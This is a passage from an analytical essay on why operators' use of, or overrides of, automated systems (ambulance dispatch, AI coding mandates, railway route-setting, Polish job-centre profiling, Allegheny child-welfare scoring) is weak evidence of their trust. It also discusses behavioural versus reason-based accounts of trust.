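Suppose an employer has 1,000 operators, 500 who trust the system more than themselves and 500 who do not, and records one decision by each. With no pressure to use the system, about 500 use it, and 88 per cent of them trust it more than themselves, so the employer can usually guess a user's attitude correctly. Under strong pressure, about 976 use it, and only 51 per cent of them trust it more than themselves. That is barely above the 50 per cent among all operators, so the employer learns almost nothing about an operator's trust from seeing them use the system.

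When use is compulsory, refusals are rarer but are stronger evidence of distrust. Under strong pressure, only about 24 of the 1,000 operators refuse, but 98 per cent of them trust themselves more than the system, compared with 88 per cent of those who would refuse without pressure. An employer who dismisses the few refusals as noise would discard the most informative part of the records.

A long record could still reveal distrust. Over 100 independent decisions under strong pressure, the distrusting operator would refuse about five times and the trusting one probably never would. But this comparison is possible only if operators can refuse, and Ruth cannot refuse after six o'clock.

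Inferring trust from use also requires the employer to know how strong the pressure is. Records of use reveal at most the total of trust minus self-confidence plus pressure, T − S + m. One operator's trust in the system may exceed her self-confidence by 3, with no pressure on her to use it. Another's self-confidence may exceed her trust by 2, with a pressure of 5. Both have a total of 3, so both use the system 95 per cent of the time and their records look the same. To tell them apart, the employer would have to ask them what they think of it, or suspend the rule for a week and see who stops using the system.

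In practice, pressure differs between operators and can change within a shift, as it would for Ruth if she had a target and had used up her two departures. Pressure may also change trust, as it perhaps did for the former airman who trusted equipment because his superiors told him to. In his case use and trust would go together, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that he used the equipment because he trusted it. Use data are therefore very weak evidence of trust where operators face strong pressure.

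### A software company's AI target

Many employers now press software developers to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them by email that they should double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. He would measure productivity in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the product.

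The company nearly doubled the figure in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the target was announced, rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI, and kept rising as that developer gained experience. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

That 90 per cent does not show whether developers trusted the tools, because He and colleagues worked from code histories and usage logs, neither of which records what developers thought of the AI. Some developers had started using an AI tool well before the target existed, and their use is better evidence of willingness. But early adopters already produced far more pull requests than their colleagues, so they may have been ambitious people who would try any new tool. Most developers began using the eventually dominant tool during the wave of adoption that followed the email,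 and their use could reflect trust, curiosity, the target or the example of colleagues.

The pressure was probably weaker than Ruth's, because the target covered output and a developer could in principle contribute to it without AI. He and colleagues use "mandate" for anything from a stated expectation to enforced adoption, and do not claim that this company enforced adoption. They cite Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, as a company that dismissed engineers for not adopting AI tools. The same level of use at Coinbase would be even weaker evidence of trust.

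The number of developers who did not use AI is also hard to interpret. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never adopted either of the two tools that the company tracked. Refusals would be revealing if the model is right, but some of the 113 may have left before they had a tool to refuse. The records start in January 2024, and the first usage logs are from February 2025.

Code reviewers also had to deal with AI output whether or not they had asked for it. Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. They may have grown to trust the AI's code, or they may equally have been short of time. The rate at which developers reversed merged changes stayed flat, so reviewers may have been right to approve them, but this doesn't show why they did.

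### Surveys of AI use and trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year about their use of AI and their trust in it. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84 per cent of respondents in 2025 were using AI tools or planned to, and 47.1 per cent used them daily. But only 33 per cent trusted the tools' accuracy, while 46 per cent distrusted it.

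These figures imply that at least about 14 per cent of respondents used AI tools daily without saying they trusted the tools' accuracy. The share would be that low only if every developer who trusted the tools also used them daily. The calculation assumes that the same people answered both questions, and some of the 14 per cent may have been neutral rather than distrustful.

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey received 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2 per cent of respondents use no AI tools, so about 83 per cent do. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない* (2026), a Japanese account of the results, reports that nearly half trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6 per cent trust it for important decisions.

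A developer can use AI for routine code and keep important decisions for herself, so the difference between 83 and 6.6 per cent should not be called a trust gap. Trust that depends on checking is also limited, because someone who checks every line before accepting it risks little if the AI is wrong. If her employer then doubled her workload, she might have to accept code she had not checked, and her use would stay the same or rise even though she was no longer doing the checking her trust depended on.

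The survey cannot show whether use rose or fell between the two years. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow changed the question, from use in the "development process" to use in a person's "role at work". The respondents also may not represent developers in general, because they chose to take part and frequent visitors to the site were more likely to see the survey.

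*Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a smaller Stack Overflow survey in which 47 per cent of weekly AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, against 38 per cent of daily users. More frequent users were somewhat less likely to name distrust, as the plant experiments would lead one to expect, but more than a third of daily users still did.

None of these percentages separates developers who chose AI from those whose employers required it, and some developers are hard to place in either group. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) describes Marc Backes, a senior software engineer who finds coding with AI less fulfilling. His manager does not push him to use it, but he feels pressure from the industry: "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind". He could stop without breaking any rule,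 so his use is not required compliance, but he fears the consequences of stopping. A count of AI users would not distinguish him from an engineer who loves the tools or one who would lose her job for not using them.

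## What do operators do when they must use a system they distrust?

After six o'clock Ruth has to send the ambulance the software names, but she still has other choices. She can check the bridge before each call. When she hears that a boat is coming, she can move a free crew across the river so that the software will find an ambulance on the right side when somebody rings. She can mark the crews on the wrong bank as unavailable, which stops the software from naming them. She can also stop reading the screen and just press the key. Before six, when she could still telephone for a code, she may decide not to because nobody will blame her for following the software.

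Ruth's options are examples of closer monitoring, early intervention, workarounds, compliance in form only, and deference for self-protection. They affect her and her patients very differently, but the dispatch log would look the same in every case because each call ends with Ruth sending the vehicle the software named.

### Monitoring and early intervention on the railway

On parts of the British railway, a system called Automated Route Setting has set train routes for several decades. It works from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to step in. They can switch it off completely, switch it off for one stretch of track, or set a route before it does. They seldom switch it off completely except in extreme disruption, but they often step in. They are therefore only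 partly obliged to use it, because the automation normally runs at their desks but they can overrule it.

Three human factors researchers observed signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. Staff reportedly used the automation (ARS) little at one centre, a great deal at another, and to varying degrees at the other two. The researchers observed each workstation three times, always from 4.30 to 6 in the afternoon, so signallers at the same workstation dealt with almost the same trains. Every five seconds, the observer coded what the signaller was doing. The 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of the system, also rated their agreement with 19 statements about it, including "I trust ARS".

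On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the session only monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on activities unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Planning and communication took up most of the rest. Individuals differed widely, even at the same desk. Across all sessions, time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent.

Signallers' overall trust in the system was neutral. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves. Three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. Yet a signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 sessions, so at least two of those three were using a system they said they distrusted. Counting only whether the automation was on would give 96 per cent use and miss this distrust.

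Distrust showed more clearly in how often signallers intervened. The researchers compared each signaller with others at the same workstation, excluding repeat sessions and two sessions with significant disruption. The eight who intervened least reported more trust than the five who intervened most.

Early intervention takes work. Signallers spent an average of nine per cent of a session, or about eight minutes, on interventions that typically lasted about eight seconds. That is roughly sixty interventions each, or one every minute and a half. The signaller who intervened most spent 17 minutes doing so. A log of manually set routes would show this effort. The study did not report train delays, so we cannot tell whether the extra interventions kept trains on time or merely duplicated the machine's work.

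The researchers had expected distrustful signallers to monitor more as well, but those who monitored most and least gave similar answers to all 19 statements. Patton's review found a modest link between distrust and monitoring, which could easily go undetected in a comparison of 14 people. Signallers may also have watched the screens less because they had someone to talk to. Monitoring still takes up the time of anyone who does it out of distrust. Signallers spent an average of 19 minutes of each session sitting up and watching actively, and usage statistics would not record this time because watching requires no keystrokes.

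Ninety minutes is also a short time for judging a person. One signaller worked the same desk on two days when everything was reportedly running smoothly, but intervened far more on one day than on the other. The researchers could not explain the difference. They recorded what signallers did but not why, and a signaller could equally have intervened out of distrust, impatience or a wish to get ahead of a problem.

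### Why understanding mattered more than reliability

In the pasteurisation experiments, operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. On the railway, signallers who seldom intervened were more likely than frequent interveners to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and thought it gave clearer information about what it was going to do. The two groups did not differ on any of the three statements about competence, and they differed on only one statement about reliability.

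The researchers suggest that reliability matters less in such workplaces because safety-critical equipment is nearly always reliable and rigorous training makes operators competent. Another reason is the study's design. The pasteurisation pump became less reliable during the experiment, but the signallers were all judging the same long-established system. Its reliability could hardly explain why one signaller intervened more than a colleague at the same desk, but their understanding of it could differ a great deal. If the system started failing every week, they would probably all intervene more.

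Understanding a system is especially useful to operators who distrust it but have to keep it running. A signaller who knows how the software will treat a late express can step in for that train and leave the rest alone, while one who finds it unpredictable has to guard against mistakes with every train. Ruth knows that the software goes wrong when the bridge is up, so she can save her attention for those evenings.

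With 19 statements, about one difference between frequent and infrequent interveners would be likely to appear by chance. The researchers found seven, so the link between attitudes and intervention is probably real, although the seven may not be independent, because someone who likes the system may agree with every favourable statement about it. A comparison of five people with eight cannot show which attitude matters most, or whether the attitudes came before the intervention habits. A signaller who leaves the automation alone sees more of what it does, and may understand it better as a result.

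### Workarounds in Polish job centres

Like signallers, job counsellors in Poland could correct their system openly, but they had reasons to do it secretly. In 2014 the Polish labour ministry introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" using 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records. For the other sixteen, a counsellor interviewed the person and chose answers from fixed lists. A hidden formula scored the person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness". The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About a third of unemployed people fell into the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all the regular programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

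Staff had good grounds for distrust. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the tool failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions they had made in advance. For example, the ministry wanted about 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others, and adjusted the formula until a trial produced roughly those shares.

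Counsellors could change the profile the software assigned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once, but in only 0.58 per cent of all cases. The share of profiles changed stayed below 4 per cent.

Counsellors had more influence over the answers they entered. One question was why the person found it hard to take up work, and counsellors had to choose from 22 answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although unemployed people often mentioned both. For a homeless person, one counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address, because employers avoided people without one. If the problem was hygiene, she chose "lack of job-search skills and self-presentation". Another asked further questions until she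 found a related difficulty that was on the list. Counsellors also said they made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score.

A counsellor who picks the nearest available answer may just be coping with a bad form. But deciding on the profile first and then making sure the client receives it is a true workaround, because the counsellor's judgement replaces the formula's result while the paperwork suggests that the formula determined the profile. This doesn't necessarily benefit the client, since the third profile offered hardly any help.

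This workaround takes little time, but it puts false information into the records. An official who later read them would conclude that homeless people mainly struggled with competition for jobs, and would have no reason to add homelessness to the list. The workaround also inflates the apparent rate of agreement with the software. Suppose counsellors openly change 6 profiles in 1,000 and steer another 50 by choosing suitable answers. They have decided 56 cases themselves, but the statistics show that they accepted the software's result in 994.

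### Compliance in form only

Some counsellors followed the procedure without making the individual diagnosis of each person's prospects that the ministry wanted. In 2014 counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed clients each, and at first had to profile existing clients as well as new ones. One short-staffed office reported interviews of about seven minutes with 60 to 70 people a day, enough to fill a working day. By December 2014 the average interview nationally lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less, leaving at most 15 seconds for each required question.

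Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not ask some of the questions. A counsellor who thought she knew the answer could fill it in herself. For example, she might conclude from a history of refused job offers that someone lacked motivation. The unemployed person could not see the screen, so could not correct her. One man told the researchers that he had not known the interview was for profiling or which profile he had received. *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, an article on why the system failed, describes how profiling became a routine procedure over time.

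Going through the motions saves the operator work, but the client may lose access to training because of an answer recorded without asking the question. Usage statistics would still look excellent, with a complete questionnaire and a profile for every person. The length of the interviews is better evidence, but it isn't enough to establish the motive, since a counsellor who believed in the tool but had 65 people to see that day would have hurried too.

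### Deference for self-protection

A counsellor who accepted the computed profile did not have to explain herself. If she changed it, she had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning in green that it recorded all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give this requirement as one reason changes were rare, because writing a justification took time and could attract scrutiny.

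Changing a profile was riskier for the counsellor than accepting it. If she changed a good profile, the record showed that she had done it, whereas if she accepted a bad one, the unemployed person lost help and had no right of appeal. The Metrorail controller who would not risk his job faced a similar choice, with much more at stake. Deferring to the system has almost no downside for the operator and may save time, but it lets through errors she has already noticed and looks the same as trust in the statistics.

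Operators can distrust a system and still defer to it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. They attribute this reluctance to policy, the organisation of the work, and hidden workarounds that made open correction unnecessary.

### Open disagreement in Allegheny County

American child-abuse hotline workers overruled a computer far more often, although they needed a supervisor's approval. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It used county records to give each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chances that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled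 the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker could still close the report if a supervisor agreed.

A fault made the tool read some records as zero, so staff sometimes saw a higher or lower score than the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether people notice when a machine is wrong. They compared the displayed scores with corrected ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

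Staff investigated only 66 per cent of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. The visits that followed suggest that they chose well. Among the families they visited in that range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

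De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Workers could still open the county's records and see information that the tool had misread, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either explanation because they were studying past decisions. If experience was the reason, the county's protection against the tool's faults could weaken as new staff replaced these workers.

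These overrides are poor evidence of distrust. A worker could trust the score as an estimate of long-term risk and still close a report, for instance because colleagues had recently investigated the family. For this reason, De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against equating adherence with trust. The 57 per cent figure also does not measure blind obedience, because a report that just missed the threshold might well deserve a visit.

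The tool changed what staff did. After it arrived, they investigated 71 per cent of reports whose corrected score qualified for the label, up from 58 per cent before. Workers may have learned something from the score, or they may have preferred not to ask a supervisor for approval to close a report. Case records can't show which, because they don't record disagreement by workers who wanted to close a report but decided not to ask.

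Researchers who spend time inside an agency can more easily see the pressure its staff are under. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of child-welfare work in Wisconsin, examines how staff used algorithmic decisions while under pressure from legislation and their own organisation.

Staff in Allegheny overruled a third of mandatory labels, while Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only the highest-risk reports and the second covers everyone profiled. The two systems also gave workers different ways to disagree. Allegheny's tool drew its score from county records, so a worker who disagreed with it had to do so openly. A Polish counsellor supplied two-thirds of the answers herself, so she could often get the profile she wanted without overriding the system.

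### What rare overrides show

Operators may seldom override a system because they trust it, because they are afraid to, because they lack time, or because they agree with its output. A simple formula shows why the rate alone cannot distinguish these reasons. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that operators notice, and a the share of those that they openly change. If operators never change a correct output, then

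override rate = e × d × a

Poland's rate of 0.58 per cent could mean that the software was wrong in 0.58 per cent of cases and counsellors corrected every mistake. It could also mean that the software was wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and that counsellors noticed half of the mistakes and openly changed about 6 per cent of those. In that case, about 19 people in 100 would be left with the wrong profile unless counsellors corrected it covertly.

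Each explanation affects a different part of the formula, so each calls for a different test.

| Why overrides are rare | What is low | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators agree because the output is usually right | e | Have operators judge a sample of cases before they see the output. |
| Operators trust the output and do not check it | d | See what they accept when the output is known to be wrong, as in Allegheny. |
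| Operators lack time | d, and perhaps a | Reduce the caseload in some offices and see whether overrides rise. |
| Operators fear the consequences | a | Drop the written justification in some offices and see whether overrides rise. |
| Operators correct the result covertly | a | Compare the answers they enter with recordings of the interviews. |

Nobody appears to have run these tests in Poland, but the government's own evaluation makes widespread trust an unlikely explanation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Those figures describe offices rather than individual counsellors, and a tool can be accurate and still useless. Even so, they are a reason not to treat an acceptance rate above 99 per cent as approval.

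Lack of time and fear of scrutiny both fit what is known about the job. So does a third explanation, that changing a profile often achieved little. In 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any help from the programmes that profiles later controlled access to. A counsellor might reasonably decline to write a justification for changing someone's profile if the programmes it would make available had no places.

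Agreement probably accounts for many cases too. A counsellor can distrust a formula in general and still think it has put a particular person in the right group. Nearly half of counsellors had changed a profile at some time, so many knew they could and were willing to. A counsellor who profiled an average caseload of 234 people once each, and changed profiles at the national rate, would have changed one or two. She may have been saving her objections for the cases she cared about most, as Ruth would if she had a target and two departures a shift.

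The most recent field research points to a mixture of causes. *How context matters* (2025), a mixed-methods study of the same Polish system, argues that earlier work focused on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on machines and neglected the circumstances in which they work. It identifies four kinds of factor that affect how well frontline staff can oversee an automated system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On this account, training counsellors to be more sceptical would achieve little if the caseload and the green warning stayed the same.

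The study is recent, but it describes older profiling software, which applied fixed scores to a questionnaire and which Poland abandoned in 2019. Counsellors could at least see the questions and guess how an answer might count. Professionals who have to use a machine-learning system may find it harder to influence the result through what they enter, which would leave them to choose between disagreeing openly and deferring to the system. The Polish findings cannot show whether this happens.

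Operators may not answer candidly when interviewers ask for their reasons. A counsellor who deferred out of fear may prefer to say that she was busy, and one who entered false answers has reason to hide it. Interviews did reveal that counsellors steered profiles, but they cannot show how many did so or how often. Counsellors might also have been more careful with a researcher in the room.

Even an override does not necessarily show distrust of the machine. In its training materials, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between an unemployed person's attitude and his answers. Ministers and staff worried that people would lie to obtain services, and the ministry kept the scoring secret partly for that reason. Some of the 0.58 per cent may therefore be cases in which the counsellor did not distrust the software but thought that her client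 was lying.

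## Do purely behavioural accounts reduce operators to components?

Because operators' reasons are so hard to establish, some researchers would study only their conduct. A behavioural account defines or measures trust only by what operators do with a system, so researchers studying Ruth would need only the dispatch log and perhaps a camera above her desk. The worry is that such an account describes her as an engineer would describe a relay, by inputs and outputs. This worry is partly about evidence and partly about how employers and designers ought to treat people.

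### The case for behaviour

Two people who read the dispatch log will agree about which ambulance Ruth sent, but they may disagree about how much she trusts the software. The patient is also affected by what she does rather than how she feels, because an ambulance from the far bank takes the same time to arrive whether she sent it gladly or with dread. Her answers to a questionnaire would probably be a poor guide to her next decision, as the Army aviators' answers were to theirs.

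*Why the Trust in Autonomy Paradigm Should be Abandonned*, by a researcher who led experimental design at the US Army Research Laboratory, takes the behavioural approach furthest. It accepts that trust in automation exists but argues that its level at any moment is irrelevant to how well a person and a machine perform together. Some operators rely too much on systems they say they distrust, while others hardly use systems they say they trust fully. Nobody can measure trust in real time or, so far, control it on purpose. The essay therefore recommends that researchers learn to predict and manage decisions.

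The essay describes one attempt, a driving task with an automated assistant. Engineers built a model that predicted whether a participant would use the assistant, and an algorithm that worked out whether that was the best choice, given the driving conditions and how well the participant had driven at the start. If it wasn't, a visual signal prompted the participant to choose differently. When participants followed the signal, joint performance rose and their workload fell. The essay gives no figures, and participants may have followed the signal mainly when it was plainly right. The essay calls the signal an "actuator", the engineering term for a device that moves part of a machine, although this signal was meant to change a person's decision.

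Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, takes a more moderate position. The paper surveys "assurances", meaning any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that affects a user's trust. In its main example, an unmanned vehicle has to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. The operator does not know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, but can approve or reject its plan, or tell it to be more cautious. If the vehicle displays its estimated chance of escape, that estimate is an assurance, and the operator's approval or rejection is a trust-related behaviour.

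In a survey, Israelsen criticises other researchers for trying to calibrate trust, and argues that designers should calibrate these behaviours instead. The survey cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance raised participants' reported trust, but their use of the system did not match what they reported. In another, by Wickens and colleagues, pilots flew with partly unreliable data, and reliability affected the outcome but had no measurable effect on their reported trust. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would have concluded that the feedback worked in the first experiment and missed the effect of reliability in the second.

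But Israelsen does not discard trust. On this account, an assurance can change what operators do only by changing their trust, and no change in trust can force them to act. Israelsen calls this more humane than treating the human as a "puppet". Assurances are meant to change behaviour, but only through the operator's own judgement, so the account is not strictly behavioural. It also depends on operators being free to choose, so an assurance could not change which ambulance Ruth sends after six o'clock.

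### A controller that adjusts what the operator sees

An engineer can go further and build a machine that steers operators by continually estimating their state of mind. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built one around a computer game. Participants searched 15 buildings in each of three missions, as fast as they could. Before each search, a robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but a participant who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. On average, half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70 per cent of the time, although participants did not know this.

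The robot could present its advice at three levels of detail, which the researchers call transparency. The lowest level included the report and the recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot sensed. The highest also added seven thermal images from inside the building, so that participants could judge for themselves.

From the choices of 196 people recruited online, Akash and colleagues estimated a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a model of something that moves between hidden states, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state and on what has just been done to it. The hidden states here are the participant's trust and workload, each either low or high. The controller then repeats four steps at every building:

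1. It starts with a belief, which is a set of probabilities that the participant's trust and workload are high. It also takes in the robot's new recommendation and whether the last one was correct.
2. For each level of detail, it calculates how many seconds the participant is likely to lose through a bad choice of armour and through slow decisions, now and at later buildings.
3. It shows the level with the lowest expected cost.
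4. It records whether the participant agreed with the robot and how long she took, and uses both to update its belief.

The update in the last step follows Bayes' rule. If s is the old hidden state, s′ the new one, a what the robot has just shown and o what the participant did, then

new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s)

The sum over all old states gives the probability that the participant has moved into state s′. The controller multiplies this by the probability that someone in that state would do what she did, then scales the results to add up to 1.

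The costs in the second step depend on a weight, ζ, which the engineer chooses:

total reward = ζ × (armour reward) + (1 − ζ) × (response-time reward)

Both rewards are negative numbers of seconds. When ζ is 0.5, the controller never shows the thermal images, because participants take too long to study them. When ζ is 0.91 or 0.95, it shows the images to participants who very probably trust the robot, so that they check its advice.

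Akash and colleagues tested these settings on another 197 people. Participants made the best choices of armour when they saw the thermal images every time, but they decided more slowly. The adaptive settings fell between constant high detail and constant low detail on both accuracy and speed. The controller therefore let engineers choose how much speed to give up for accuracy, but it did not beat the best fixed setting on either measure.

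### What the controller calls trust

The researchers fitted this model to choices and response times, without any trust ratings. They assumed that trust affects only whether people agree with the robot, and that workload affects only how long they take. In the model, a participant with high trust agrees 97.9 per cent of the time and one with low trust disagrees 99.7 per cent of the time, so "trust" is almost equivalent to agreement. If the controller starts with even odds that a participant's trust is high, a single agreement raises that probability to 99.7 per cent.

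The model can mistake a response to the rules of the game for a change in trust. Suppose a participant has worked out that the robot is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees only its recommendation. When it advises light armour, gunmen are present 30 per cent of the time, so with light armour she would lose an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds. With heavy armour she would lose 7, so she should refuse the advice. When the robot advises heavy armour, she would lose an average of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 seconds with light armour, so she should accept. She has the same accurate opinion of the robot both times, but the model would take her refusal as evidence of low trust and her acceptance as evidence of high trust.

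Advice to wear light armour is worth following only if the robot is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The fitted model is consistent with participants having sensed this. When the robot advised heavy armour, the probability of moving to high trust, or staying there, was always above 91 per cent. Akash and colleagues describe this as over-trust, but they also note that participants were cautious, and caution alone could explain the result.

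The mistake is larger when operators are obliged to comply. If Ruth's employer installed a similar controller, she would agree with the software on every call after six, and the controller's estimate of the probability that she trusted the software would soon exceed 99 per cent. It might then show her pictures of the raised bridge to make her more sceptical. She would spend time looking at evidence of something she already knew, and she could not change the decision anyway. If she hesitated before pressing the key because she hated doing it, the controller would treat the delay as a sign of high workload, because its model includes no other cause of slow responses.

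Akash and colleagues wrote about people who make the final decision themselves, and did not design the controller for Ruth's situation. They call agreement "compliance", though their participants could refuse the robot's advice. Within the game, a model that predicts the next choice may be useful even if "trust" is the wrong name for its hidden state.

### The operator as part of a control loop

Engineers described operators by their inputs and outputs long before anyone studied trust in automation. During the Second World War they had to build guns and radar sets whose accuracy depended on the person steering them. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, wrote two papers on the human operator, published posthumously in 1947 and 1948. The first treats the operator as "an engineering system" and the second treats man as "an element in a control system". In such a system, a device measures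 how far something is from where it should be and acts to reduce the difference. A gunner following an aircraft does the same. Craik argued that the gunner makes separate corrections, about two a second, and a designer who knows this can allow for it in the gun.

In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, turned the description into a recommendation. They cited evidence that operators respond more precisely and consistently when their tasks are simpler, at least for short periods. They concluded that a control system works best when its mechanical parts are designed so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier". An amplifier strengthens a signal without evaluating it. This may be good advice for keeping a gunsight steady, but it does not help a gunner notice that he is following the wrong aircraft.

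Designers also had to divide work between people and machines. Many used the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does better. In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan quoted two specialists, Swain and Wohl, who had found that there was still no adequate method for dividing the work. Jordan blamed the comparison itself. He argued that engineers could compare people with machines only by describing people in the terms they used for machines, and that a machine could replace anyone whose work fitted that description. He wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary.

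Later critics described how automation changed the work of the operators who remained. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who see operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that cannot be automated, including deciding what to do when something abnormal happens. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A record of behaviour in such a job would be almost empty for most of the shift. Dekker and Woods (2002) objected to lists like Fitts's because automation, besides taking over tasks, changes how people work and requires them to adapt their skills and routines.

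Birmingham and Taylor state the component view explicitly, as advice to designers. Jordan explicitly rejects it, but he was criticising a method for dividing up work. Bainbridge, and Dekker and Woods, imply a similar criticism of the design of automation. The charge that behavioural accounts of trust reduce operators to components extends these criticisms to a different subject, so it needs its own argument.

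### The argument against behavioural accounts

The argument has three premises:

1. Operators can take the same action out of trust, out of fear or because somebody ordered it.
2. An account that records only the action cannot tell these cases apart.
3. The cases differ in the operator's reasons, in what she knows, and in how far she is responsible for the result.

A purely behavioural account therefore leaves out the operator's reasons, knowledge and responsibility. The charge that it reduces her to a component is the further claim that anyone who uses the account treats her as a thing that has none of these.

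Ruth and Daniel's case establishes the first premise, because their employer can order them to use the software but perhaps not to trust it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may be unable to will themselves to trust someone when they have no evidence that the person is trustworthy.

The third premise gets support from research on a different question, whether soldiers can trust weapons that choose their own targets. In *"Trust but Verify": The Difficulty of Trusting Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish trust based only on predictability and reliability from a deeper trust based on understanding the other party's values, beliefs and dispositions. In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust.

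Soldiers need only thin trust in a vehicle, because it is enough to know what it will do. They need thick trust in one another because conditions in battle change quickly and training cannot cover them all, so they have to know why their comrades act as they do. An autonomous weapon may behave in new ways even in familiar conditions, which makes thin trust difficult, and soldiers are unlikely to know its reasons, if it has any. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy will mean less trust. They suggest giving such a weapon a specialist handler (as armies do with animals), training it alongside its unit, or changing how forces develop and buy weapons so that everyone involved understands them. Danks says in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation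 without knowing what it prioritises.

In the slides, thin trust, labelled "behavioral", is a soldier's trust in what a machine will do. The slides do not discuss measuring trust by what the soldier does or claim that anyone treats soldiers as components, but their distinction also applies to what a manager knows about Ruth. From the log he can predict that she will send whichever ambulance the software selects, which gives him thin trust in her. This is enough while conditions stay the same. Suppose a fault one night makes the software send every crew to the wrong district. Daniel may follow it for several calls before he suspects anything. Ruth, who already checks its choices, will probably ring her supervisor at home after the first. The manager could not have predicted this difference from the log, although it would matter more than anything he had learned from it.

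RUSI, a British defence think tank, holds that people can trust AI if they have certain expectations of its behaviour, "without reference to intentionality or morality". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a similar dispute among philosophers over whether trusting a person means only expecting her to do what one has entrusted to her, or also expecting her to do it from a motive such as goodwill. The premise about operators does not depend on who is right about weapons, because Ruth certainly has reasons.

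Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who studies expertise, also objects to treating trust as a level that an instrument could read. He regards trusting as an activity in which people find out what a machine can do, meet exceptions and revise their reasons for relying on it. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) describes trusting as emergent, and presents this idea as an alternative to listing the factors that influence trust and proposing ways to design it in. Ruth may have learned that the software copes well with football traffic and badly with the bridge, and she would test it again if she heard that the bridge timetable had been added. Neither the log nor a questionnaire score of 4 out of 10 records any of this. The Army researcher's essay also calls trust an emergent property, yet concludes that its level does not matter. If trusting is a changing set of reasons, a poor correlation between its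 "level" and use is less surprising, and does not show that the reasons have no effect.

### Can more data recover the reasons?

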